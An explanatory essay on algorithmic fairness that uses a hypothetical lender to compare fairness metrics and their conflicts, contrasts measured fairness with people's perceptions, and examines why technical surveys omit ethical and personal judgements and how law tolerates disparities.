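# Ethical and Personal Judgements of Algorithmic Fairness, and Why Technical Surveys Omit Them

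## Measured fairness and judged fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems treat people fairly when they make, or help officials and firms make, decisions such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Computer scientists do most of this research, and they mostly treat fairness as something to measure. They define a fairness metric, a formula that scores how differently a model treats groups or similar individuals, and then look for ways to improve the score. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have instead studied how fair a decision seems to the people it affects. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can meet the technical requirements its designers set and still seem unjust to the people it decides about.

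A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 510 of 1,000 in group B. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. Group membership is a protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which the model must not discriminate, with discrimination defined by the chosen fairness metric.

People usually state the disparity as a difference or a ratio. The difference is 60% − 51% = 9 percentage points. The ratio is 51/60 = 0.85, so an applicant from group B is 85% as likely to be approved as an applicant from group A. The two measures can give quite different impressions. A lender that approved 10% of one group and 1% of the other would also have a difference of 9 points, but a ratio of 0.1.

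### Five metrics

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves the application, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant from group A.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender misses demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, by 9 percentage points. This metric is easy to check because an auditor needs only the lender's decisions, not knowledge of who would have repaid, and it can be applied to any group. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, apply it to people whose weekly routines take them to the same combination of places, a grouping that could stand in for religion or income. But Hardt,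 Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, it rules out even a model that predicts repayment perfectly.

Their alternative is equal opportunity, which compares only the people who would repay:

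P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

To apply these we need to know more about the lender's applicants.

| | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 525 (75%) | 300 | 75 (25%) | 600 (60%) |
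| Group B | 520 | 390 (75%) | 480 | 120 (25%) | 510 (51%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, with the same 9-point gap in approvals as before. (A real lender could not fill in this table, since it never learns what the people it turned down would have done.)

Conditional statistical parity compares applicants who are alike on some factor that counts as a legitimate reason for treating people differently. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, illustrate it with detention before trial: black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should face the same detention rate. With L for the legitimate factor, the requirement is

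P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

Suppose the lender approves 75% of high-income applicants and 45% of low-income applicants in both groups. Suppose also that half of group A and a fifth of group B have high incomes. Group A's approval rate is then 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 45 = 60%, and group B's is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 45 = 51%. The whole gap disappears if income counts as a legitimate reason for approving applicants at different rates, but the data can't settle whether it should count. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that a decision maker can game the metric by choosing which factors count as legitimate, and recommends that domain experts or legal officers make that choice instead.

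Counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant at a time. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's decision would stay the same if the protected attribute had been different. Write D(A) for the decision an applicant would have received as a member of group A, and D(B) likewise. For someone in group B with characteristics x, the requirement is

P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

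and the mirror image must hold for group A. Working out D(A) takes a causal model, a set of equations that state which characteristics influence which. Whatever group membership causes will change along with it. If prejudiced employers hold down incomes in group B, then this applicant would have earned more as a member of group A, and a lender that relies on income will in general fail the test. This is the same lender that passes conditional statistical parity with income as the legitimate factor.

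Counterfactual fairness is often defined more simply, as getting the same prediction when the protected attribute is changed and every other value is left as it was. Lin Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *I think this is fair*. This is a much weaker test, since any model that does not use the attribute passes automatically. The causal version has a different problem. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped devise the metric, stresses that two causal models can fit all the same data, including experimental data, and still imply different answers about which predictors are counterfactually fair.

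### Why the metrics conflict

Groups A and B differ in their base rates, here the share of applicants who would repay: 70% and 52%. That difference is enough to set the metrics against each other. A group's approval rate is an average of the rate among its good payers and the rate among its defaulters, with the base rate as the weight. Under equalized odds both of those rates are the same across groups (75% and 25% for this lender), so the gap in approvals has to be

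(0.75 − 0.25) × (0.70 − 0.52) = 0.09

It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves defaulters at the same rate as good payers, which would make the model useless.

If the lender closes the gap anyway by approving 90 more people in group B, it violates equalized odds, whatever mix of defaulters and good payers it adds. If all 90 will default, equal opportunity still holds, but the lender now approves 210 of group B's 480 defaulters, or 44%, against 25% in group A. If all 90 are good payers, it approves 480 of group B's 520 good payers, or 92%, against 75% in group A.

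Lenders also care about the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. This is 525/600 = 87.5% in group A and 390/510 = 76.5% in group B. Predictive parity is the requirement that these shares match. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects it to the error rates with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the lender, p is the base rate, PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, FPR the share of defaulters it approves, and FNR the share of good payers it rejects. If FNR stays at 25% in both groups and group B's PPV rises to 87.5%, the equation requires group B's FPR to fall from 25% to about 12%. The lender would then approve roughly 446 people in group B instead of 510, and the gap in approvals would grow from 9 points to more than 15. So the same change could make the lender's approvals fairer on PPV and less fair on demographic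 parity.

Chouldechova examined COMPAS, commercial software that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The vendor replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both findings are correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ this much, an imperfect score that predicts reoffending equally well for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for both.

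Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores in general. It concerns three conditions. Scores must be calibrated, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in each group. People who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if the data are close to one of those two cases. With unequal base rates and an imperfect model, the lender will therefore show a disparity on some reasonable metric whatever it does.

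Kusner and colleagues argue that if group membership is itself a cause of default, then default is the wrong basis for decisions, and it matters little that two metrics built on it cannot be reconciled. I find it hard to see how a lender could ignore default altogether.

 Still, the argument moves attention to where the unequal base rates came from, and the approval figures alone cannot reveal that.

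### Mitigation and the remainder it permits

A mitigation method changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured disparity. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts 341 publications by the stage at which they intervene, counting some at more than one. Before training (123 publications), the method alters the data, for instance by relabelling past cases close to the line between approval and refusal. During training (212), it changes what the model learns to do. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) retrains repeatedly, adjusting the penalties for breaking a fairness constraint, to find the model with the lowest error among those that satisfy it. After training (56), the method adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting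 different cut-off scores for different groups. This also sacrifices one kind of fairness, since a single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider an important understanding of equality in its own right.

The constraint can allow disparity up to a bound ε (epsilon), a small number that the designer picks. The method then searches for the most accurate model within that bound. The gap this permits between groups depends on how disparity is measured. For demographic parity, Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the average over all applicants, not with the other group. The lender's average is 55.5%. Group A is 4.5 points above it and group B is 4.5 points below, so the 9-point gap between them passes a bound of 5 points. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on mitigation methods, notes that for one method of this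 family the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound.

Auditors can use a tolerance in the same way. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) treats a disparity up to a preset limit as acceptable and anything above it as a violation. An auditor usually sees only a sample, so the observed gap can exceed the limit by chance even when the true gap does not. With 1,000 applicants per group, the usual 95% margin of error around the lender's 9 points is a little over 4 points either way. With 100 per group it is nearly 14 points, so the lender might have no gap at all. The paper therefore develops separate tests for auditors who want to avoid false accusations and for those who want to avoid missing a violation. These tests require a limit but cannot determine what it should be, and the paper leaves that choice to the legal, ethical or practical context.

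### What people judge when they judge fairness

Organisational psychologists have studied for decades what makes employees regard a pay decision or a promotion as fair. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) combined the results of 183 such studies. In this literature, an act is "just" if most people perceive it to be so. Calling an act just therefore describes how people perceive it, whether or not they are right.

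Distributive fairness concerns outcomes. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they put in to what they get out with someone else's. Later researchers added other rules, such as equality and need, and found that the setting affects which rule people rely on most.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, found that people would give up control over the decision as long as they could control how they presented their case. Gerald Leventhal later proposed that a fair procedure is consistent and unbiased, uses accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, fits prevailing ethical standards and considers the views of the groups it affects.

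Interactional fairness concerns whether people are given reasons and treated with respect, which some researchers count as two separate kinds of fairness. People do not always distinguish the categories, and a few studies found correlations above 0.7 between procedural and distributive judgements. But Colquitt and colleagues found that each category still explains something about perceived fairness that the others do not.

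Researchers have since applied this scheme to algorithmic hiring, facial recognition and software that reads emotions in job interviews, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026). The metrics look narrow by comparison. Lin Luo and colleagues report 109 proposed metrics for outcomes, but describe standard metrics for procedures as limited and interactional fairness as hard to measure at all. Lindermayr and colleagues say that formal metrics may fail to capture respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision.

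Three people in group B whom the lender has rejected might react differently to learning of the 9-point gap. Hanna, who has large debts, finds it acceptable because she learns that the lender approves 75% of good payers in either group and concludes that its decisions follow repayment. If she thought credit should go where people need it most, the same figures might appal her. Piotr's file records the wrong income, and the lender offers no way to correct it, so he would call the system unfair even if there were no gap. Dele received a score and a refusal, with no reasons. He takes the gap for prejudice, but he might come to accept it if somebody explained it and told him what would have got him the loan.

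These reactions are invented, but Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) recorded similar ones in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, when they showed 19 people in a British city a series of fictional automated decisions. One participant agreed with a refusal because the applicant's existing debts showed that they couldn't repay. Another thought the debts were relevant but counted for too much. A third approved of a refusal that came with alternatives, such as asking for a smaller loan. The title quotes a participant who objected to judging any person by statistics about other people. None of the 19 stood to lose a loan, so their answers show the range of reasons people give, but not how rejected applicants feel.

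### Four questions about one gap

One can ask four different things about the lender, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- What is the disparity? On approvals it is 9 points, on equal opportunity zero, and on predictive parity 11 points. Data answer this, once somebody has chosen the groups and the metric.
- What does the law permit? Statutes, regulators and courts answer this. A ratio of 0.85 would clear the "four-fifths" rule in US guidelines on employee selection, but those guidelines govern hiring, not lending.
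- What is ethically justified? This takes reasons. Someone has to argue whether income is a proper ground for refusing credit if prejudice has depressed it, and how a wrongful refusal compares with a bad loan.
- What do people accept? Interviews, surveys and experiments answer this, and the answer for Hanna may differ from the answer for Piotr.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Chouldechova makes part of this point by calling fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. People can also accept an algorithm without its use being justified. In *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory* (2023), Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge a hiring algorithm. The workers rated it as fairer when they were told how it reached its decisions as well as what it decided, even when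 this information revealed that the algorithm used gender as a main feature.

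## What technical surveys cover and why they leave perceptions out

Newcomers to algorithmic fairness often learn the field from review articles, most of which are technical surveys organised by metrics and mitigation methods. A technical survey describes several ways to measure the lender's 9-point gap and dozens of ways to shrink it, but it usually contains much less about when such a gap is justified or what rejected applicants think of it.

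### The complaint about earlier reviews

*Algorithmic Fairness: A Tolerance Perspective* (Renqiang Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes six earlier reviews and objects that "these investigations overlook the ethical and personal perception aspects of algorithmic systems". It sorts fairness problems by how much unfairness the law, ethics and individuals will tolerate.

Four of the six reviews deal with what unfairness is and where it comes from. Dong and colleagues cover graph mining, Wang and colleagues cover recommender systems, Garg and colleagues start from the harms unfair systems cause, and Chen and colleagues look for bias in data, models and results. The other two cover mitigation, Pessach and Shmueli at every stage and Wan and colleagues only during training. The objection comes right after these two, so it may apply only to them.

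Pessach and Shmueli's survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports how people perceive fairness in two sentences of its conclusion. When researchers asked users about the mathematical definitions, users tended to prefer demographic parity, "probably due to the difficulty of grasping more complex definitions of fairness". This explanation is a guess, and it treats a preference as a failure of understanding. Users may prefer demographic parity because they think approval rates should be equal. The two sentences appear in a paragraph about transparency, where they support better explanations and have no bearing on which metric to choose. The survey also advises anyone choosing a metric to consider its legal, social and ethical context, but doesn't say what to look for.

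So "overlook" is too strong for this survey, although two sentences is not much.

### What seven surveys contain

The objection might still hold for technical surveys in general. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) describes 23 types of bias and ten definitions of fairness. Its one sentence on public perception mentions a study of what people think of some of these definitions, but not what the study found. Mehrabi and colleagues almost certainly knew of such work, since one of the survey's five authors, Nripsuta Saxena, led an experiment on public attitudes to fairness definitions that was published the same year. The survey also notes that cultures differ in what they regard as fair, and that most work on fairness constraints comes from the West.

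In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) state that they focus on technical approaches, but they spend much of their conclusion on what those approaches miss. They say that machine-learning researchers often overlook philosophical and ethical debates about fairness. They relay complaints that mathematical definitions of fairness often fail to match social, economic or legal ones, and that researchers talk too little with affected communities. They also cite several studies of people's differing views, including one in which women and men disagreed about whether gender should be a protected attribute. They list all of these as open problems, so a practitioner would learn that people disagree but not what to do about it.

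The main exception is a survey for database researchers, *Managing bias and unfairness in data for decision support* (Balayn, Lofi and Houben, 2021), which has a subsection on conflicting perceptions of fairness. Balayn, Lofi and Houben report that different stakeholders value different notions of fairness, and sometimes several at once. They define a bias as any systematic difference in outcomes between classes of people or things, and call it an "undesired bias" when stakeholders or other people it affects consider it a problem. But they describe the study of perceptions only as a way to pick the most relevant of the existing definitions of fairness, and the subsection does not cover how large a disparity people would accept.

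Two of the surveys cover only mitigation. Hort and colleagues collected their 341 publications from what they call an "algorithmic point of view". *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) analyses 33 methods from 25 papers, all for systems that give a yes-or-no answer. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) is meant to be broader and includes a section on user experience and ethics.

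| Survey | Stated scope | Search terms and inclusion rule | Organising scheme | Human studies and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Bias and fairness across AI | Introduction describes no search | Type of bias, definition, area of AI | One sentence on public perception; a remark on cultural differences |
| Pessach and Shmueli | Causes, metrics, mitigation and emerging topics | No search described | Stage of intervention | Two sentences on users' preferences; advice to consider ethical context |
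| Caton and Haas | Technical approaches | Introduction describes no search | Stage of intervention, then 11 method areas | Differing views, ethics and affected communities, as open problems |
| Balayn and colleagues | Bias and unfairness in decision support | Keywords about unfairness, across ten fields that include human-computer interaction | Direction of research | Subsection on conflicting perceptions |
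| Hort and colleagues | Bias mitigation for classifiers | Terms such as "bias mitigation" and "fairness-aware"; papers must describe human biases, address classification and use tabular data | Stage of intervention, then 13 categories | Acknowledges work in law, health and criminal justice as outside its focus |
| Waller and colleagues (2023) | Bias mitigation for yes-or-no classifiers | "Bias", "discrimination" and "fairness", among papers that use standard datasets; only papers that propose a method | Stage of intervention | Calls fairness a cross-disciplinary issue that depends on context |
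| Kheya and colleagues | Definitions, bias, mitigation, user experience, ethics | Search string for a graph of publication counts | Definition, type of bias, sector, technique | One section on user experience and ethical principles |

Kheya and colleagues also compared the coverage of eight topics in 22 other surveys. By their count, all 22 cover mitigation and 13 cover definitions of fairness, but only three cover ethical considerations and one covers the effect of bias on user experience.

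These figures need care, even though they look like strong support for the complaint. The people who assigned the ticks wanted to show what their own survey adds. User experience is also different from perceived fairness. The section on it deals mostly with people who lose patience with irrelevant adverts or recommendations, and it repeats the view that a good experience is "engaging, fun and addictive". The people a model affects may not be its users at all. When the lender's model rejects an applicant, its user is the loan officer. The ethics section lists principles such as transparency, privacy and doing no harm, without specifying how much disparity any of them would permit. So even the survey with ticks in every column offers little guidance on how much unfairness is acceptable.

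### Why perceptions drop out

The best-documented reason that technical surveys omit perceptions is their rules for choosing papers. Hort and colleagues searched six repositories for publications that paired a term such as "machine learning" with one such as "debias" or "discrimination-aware". They then read the abstracts and discarded papers that did not apply debiasing. Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people about fictional automated decisions, and their study could not have met this requirement because it did not apply debiasing. Hort and colleagues don't say that they meant to exclude such studies, but their rule excludes them.

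Surveys also draw papers from earlier surveys. Hort and colleagues began with 100 publications from four earlier surveys, including those by Mehrabi, by Pessach and Shmueli, and by Caton and Haas. They took only publications with mitigation methods, so they left out any other work on perceptions that those surveys had cited. Waller and colleagues (2023) started from a list that another group had compiled by looking for papers that test on standard fairness datasets, then filtering them by citations and venue. From this list, Waller and colleagues kept the papers that proposed methods for yes-or-no classifiers. An interview study would probably have failed the first filter, since it does not need a test dataset.

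Technical surveys usually group fairness methods by whether they apply before, during or after training, which leaves no obvious place for perceptions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents this as the traditional division. It is useful to engineers because it shows what access each method requires. For example, someone who cannot retrain a vendor's model can still adjust its outputs. But people's judgements matter mostly before these stages, when somebody decides which disparity to reduce, and after them, when applicants learn the result.

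None of the seven surveys attributes its omissions to the taxonomy, so this cause is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The surveys by Pessach and Shmueli and by Caton and Haas both use the three stages and still discuss perceptions, though only at the end, after the methods. Mehrabi and colleagues organise most of their survey by type of bias and area of AI, and they say less about perceptions than either of the other two. The taxonomy seems to influence where perceptions appear more than whether they appear.

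Benchmarks may better explain why technical surveys leave perceptions out. A researcher who proposes a mitigation method has to show that it beats earlier ones, which requires a shared dataset and a score that a computer can calculate. Waller and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had tested 32 of the 33 methods they counted on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Nobody in that dataset had applied for anything or been the subject of a decision, so there are no affected people to ask for an opinion. The German Credit dataset, which researchers had used for 15 of the methods, does describe 1,000 bank customers. It includes their savings, housing and employment, but not their opinions of how the bank treated them.

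Caton and Haas document this reliance on what they call convenience datasets, and they are sympathetic because companies can't simply hand their customers' data to researchers. These datasets probably also push perceptions out of surveys, though this is again an inference. Researchers could build a benchmark out of people's ratings of decisions, but they would have to choose whose ratings to collect, which they don't have to do when they use a census file.

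The surveys follow a similar habit in choosing which metrics to treat as standard. Pessach and Shmueli asked which measures researchers should use to evaluate new methods. Hort and colleagues quote the question and respond by recording which metrics, datasets and comparisons appear in the papers they collected. This is useful, but a metric can be popular for reasons unrelated to its merits. Kheya and colleagues observe, for example, that developers tend to settle for demographic parity because it is simple.

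Separate publication venues may be another reason surveys leave perceptions out. Balayn and colleagues place the study of perceptions in human-computer interaction, which was one of the fields they searched, and this probably helps explain why they found so much more than the others. Of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 139 appeared at AI venues, 59 at data venues, and only 25 at FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to the fairness and ethics of AI systems.

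But separate venues are not much of a barrier. Saxena published an experiment on public attitudes at AIES, where computer scientists who work on fairness also publish, and Kheya and colleagues cite it as a source for their taxonomy of fairness definitions. Binns and colleagues published their interviews at a conference of the ACM, a computing society whose repository Hort and colleagues searched. Survey authors could have found this work, and some did, but they had no use for it in a review of methods.

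Some surveys also settle moral questions in passing, which leaves them little reason to cover perceptions. Hort and colleagues treat fairness as the absence of bias, and say fair treatment means that decisions are independent of attributes such as race and that people get what they merit. They give equal rates of positive treatment across groups as an example. For the lender, these ideas conflict if merit means repaying the loan, because the two groups repay at different rates.

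Mehrabi and colleagues give a more striking case, which they call explainable discrimination. Men in the Adult dataset earn more than women on average, and they also work longer hours. The survey concludes from this correlation that such a difference in income is acceptable and legal because working hours explain it, and that ignoring the hours to equalise incomes would be reverse discrimination. It does not say who finds the difference acceptable. People may well disagree about why women work fewer paid hours, and about whether this excuses the gap. If women do so because they look after children, some would call the difference in hours a choice, while others would see it as part of the injustice.

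Caton and Haas describe a related assumption across the field, that unfairness has the same egalitarian value in every context. The texts therefore document the assumptions, but it is harder to tell whether these assumptions cause surveys to omit perceptions, since an author who had never thought of including perceptions might write the same sentences.

Distrust of human judgement may be another cause. Pessach and Shmueli remark that biased algorithms seem easier to fix than biased humans. Kheya and colleagues warn that people are subjective and inconsistent, and that letting them define bias could create a conflict of interest. These are reasonable worries about the people who label data or operate a system. Balayn and colleagues describe a hiring study in which the mix of men and women an algorithm put forward could bias the final human choice. But these worries are a weaker reason not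 to ask affected people what they think. Using a metric also involves subjective judgement, since someone has to choose it.

Some early surveys can be excused for leaving perceptions out, because there was little research to cover. As late as 2021, Balayn and colleagues wrote that few papers had studied how people perceive the fairness of these systems, and they cited about half a dozen. A survey from 2019 had even less research to draw on.

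### The case for a narrow scope

Surveys can reasonably limit their scope, and most of the ones above state that they do. An engineer whose bank has already chosen equal opportunity needs to know which methods achieve it, what data they require and how much they reduce accuracy. A chapter on public attitudes wouldn't help. The literature is also far too large for one article, as the 341 publications on mitigation alone suggest. Readers interested in perceptions can look elsewhere, such as the 2022 systematic review by Starke and colleagues.

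This is a good defence, because much of what Renqiang Luo and colleagues complain about follows from the surveys' subject, which is methods. The defence works less well for surveys that offer advice. Pessach and Shmueli set out to guide readers on which mechanism to use in which setting, and conclude that the choice depends on whether true outcomes are available, whether the system can see the protected attribute when it is in use, and "the desired definition of fairness". An engineer can find out the first two, but the third depends on whose desires count, which metrics and benchmarks cannot settle.

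Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, call the earlier surveys predominantly technical and warn that a focus on metrics may lead to neglect of social and legal perspectives. They ask people who develop a new method to state which notion of fairness its metric represents and which legal definition it meets, and they supply a checklist for this. They also want systems to explain their decisions well enough for stakeholders to judge the fairness for themselves. Most of their argument concerns law, so it leaves open how anyone should use those judgements. Still, a survey could report the answers to such a checklist without widening its scope very much.

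### When the omission becomes an error

Problems arise when someone concludes that a method makes a system fair because it reduces a disparity. Hort and colleagues use "bias mitigation" and "fairness improvement" as synonyms. This is harmless within a survey that has defined its terms, but when a company reads the survey and describes its product as fair, it may leave out the definition.

An example from Waller and colleagues (2024) shows what the phrase can hide. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and a model selects four of the men and two of the women for interview, so women's selection rate is half that of men. A mitigation method changes the result to three men and three women. The ratio rises to 100%, and by this metric the system is now perfectly fair. But one man has lost his interview, and he may find that a woman with a similar application has got one. Waller and colleagues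 point out that choosing her because she is a woman would be positive discrimination, which UK law allows only in special cases. The new result may well be better, for instance if the original model had underrated the women, but we can't tell from the rise in the ratio whether it had.

Renqiang Luo and colleagues make a similar leap when they conclude that the methods they review for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, establish "a zero-tolerance approach" to such stereotypes. Pessach and Shmueli describe one influential method, which finds the direction in the numbers that separates words like "he" from words like "she" and removes that component from words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of occupations. The measured bias of those words is then zero by definition. But they also report a later study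 which found that some of these methods only hide the bias, and that a simple classifier could still recover most of the gender information. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that no stereotypes remain, and even weaker evidence that people would find any remaining ones tolerable.

A survey can avoid this by specifying for whom a system is fair. Balayn and colleagues make a start by matching metrics to the people who might ask for them. An applicant wants to know the chance of being wrongly refused a loan, and the bank wants to know how many of the people it turned down would have repaid. Society, in their account, wants to know whether the people who get loans are demographically balanced.

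The hypothetical lender is fair only by the applicant's standard, since it refuses good payers equally often in both groups. Among the people it turns down, 44% in group A (175 of 400) would have repaid, compared with 27% in group B (130 of 490). Approval rates also still differ by 9 percentage points. Calling this lender fair or unfair in a survey would therefore mean choosing between the applicant's standard and someone else's without saying so.

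This is only a start, because Balayn and colleagues assigned the questions by reasoning about what each party would want, without asking the parties. Piotr, the applicant whose file recorded the wrong income, would want a way to correct it, which none of the three questions covers.

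## Legal, ethical and personal tolerance, and the numbers behind them

Renqiang Luo and colleagues organise their survey around tolerance, which they define as "the degree to which variations in fairness outcomes are acceptable". In their scheme, legal tolerance for unfairness is zero, ethical tolerance is limited, and personal tolerance is flexible because people differ in what bothers them. A working scheme of this kind would help the hypothetical lender decide what to do about its 9-point gap in approvals.

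### Three levels of tolerance

The legal level covers discrimination by gender, race and other attributes that statutes protect. Renqiang Luo and colleagues include Amazon's recruitment system, which favoured men because it had learned from past hiring, and a healthcare algorithm that gave black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients. Correcting the healthcare algorithm would have raised black patients' share of places on an extra-help programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

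The ethical level covers politics and pricing. Google's search snippets tend to amplify partisanship, for example, and pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Some sellers also charge VIP members more than new customers for the same item. Renqiang Luo and colleagues put such cases under ethics because they think the law lacks clear rules for them.

The personal level covers recommender systems and search rankings, which tend to favour popular items and items similar to a user's earlier choices. Some users like this, but others want variety, and even a fan of *The Big Bang Theory* may get annoyed if a system keeps recommending it.

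Renqiang Luo and colleagues are right to separate the size of a disparity from the judgement that it is unacceptable, and to ask who makes that judgement. They also discuss harms that have little to do with protected attributes, such as collusion between pricing algorithms, which would be hard to place in a survey organised by metrics.

But they sort the cases inconsistently. They class constantly recommending sports news to men as a legal issue, because it violates men's right to diverse news, although they treat narrow recommendations elsewhere as a matter of taste. They class higher ride-hailing fares in less white neighbourhoods as an ethical issue, although this looks like indirect racial discrimination, for which they demand zero tolerance. Each case raises a legal question, an ethical question and a question about what the people involved will accept. The scheme would work better if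 they asked all three questions about every case.

### Disparities the law permits

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example from lending. A model discriminates directly if it uses an applicant's gender. If it ignores gender but relies on income, which differs on average between men and women, it may discriminate indirectly. US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

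It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company has used location as a stand-in for race. Amazon once offered same-day delivery all around Roxbury, a central neighbourhood of Boston where 59% of residents were black, but not in Roxbury itself. The company said demographics had played no part in this, which outsiders couldn't check from the delivery map alone, and later extended the service to the whole city.

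Zero tolerance reasonably describes how the law treats most direct discrimination. In the UK's Equality Act 2010, for example, the definition of direct discrimination allows a justification only for age. Zero tolerance does not describe how the law treats indirect discrimination, whose definition allows for justification. Under the Act, a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is not indirect discrimination if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". An EU directive on the equal treatment of men and women at work similarly allows such a practice if it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". US employers can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".

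Suppose group A is men, group B is women, and the lender has to defend its use of income under the British test. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that income helps to predict repayment, and that no other measure, such as a record of paying rent on time, would predict it about as well while disadvantaging women less. A court would also weigh the lender's benefit against the harm to the women it rejects. The law would permit the 9-point gap if the use of income passed this test, but even a 3-point gap could be unlawful if it failed.

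One could defend the phrase "zero tolerance" by applying it only to disparities that nobody can justify. Renqiang Luo and colleagues seem to want more, since they praise a news recommendation method that aims to "entirely eliminate the impact of gender".

Much therefore depends on what counts as a justification, and Regoli and colleagues find the legal concepts fuzzy. An employer might call any characteristic job-related if it correlates with performance. But if everything that improves a prediction counted as a business necessity, they point out, the law would prohibit hardly any indirect discrimination.

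A policy of zero tolerance for disparities can also be illegal if removing them means holding groups to different standards, which is direct discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about firefighters in New Haven, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not take race-based action to remove a disparity without "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

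### US enforcement in late 2026

Legal tolerance also changes with the government. The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

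The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, went further on 9 June. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, that the commission's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is unconstitutional. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines.

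The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* summarises the main objection, which is that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. The objection applies to any numerical limit that carries a penalty, because an employer can meet the limit by choosing people by group. It is weaker against a limit that only triggers an investigation.

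The office also wants a much easier test of business necessity. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Almost any useful predictor would pass, the outcome Regoli and colleagues warned about.

Other agencies have since dropped the guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed them from its hiring regulations in July. The Labor Department rescinded the federal contractor rules that contained them, effective 26 October, as HR Daily Advisor reported. The EEOC plans to rescind them too. In its agenda, it projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, although a National Law Review article noted that the rule had not yet appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact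 Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

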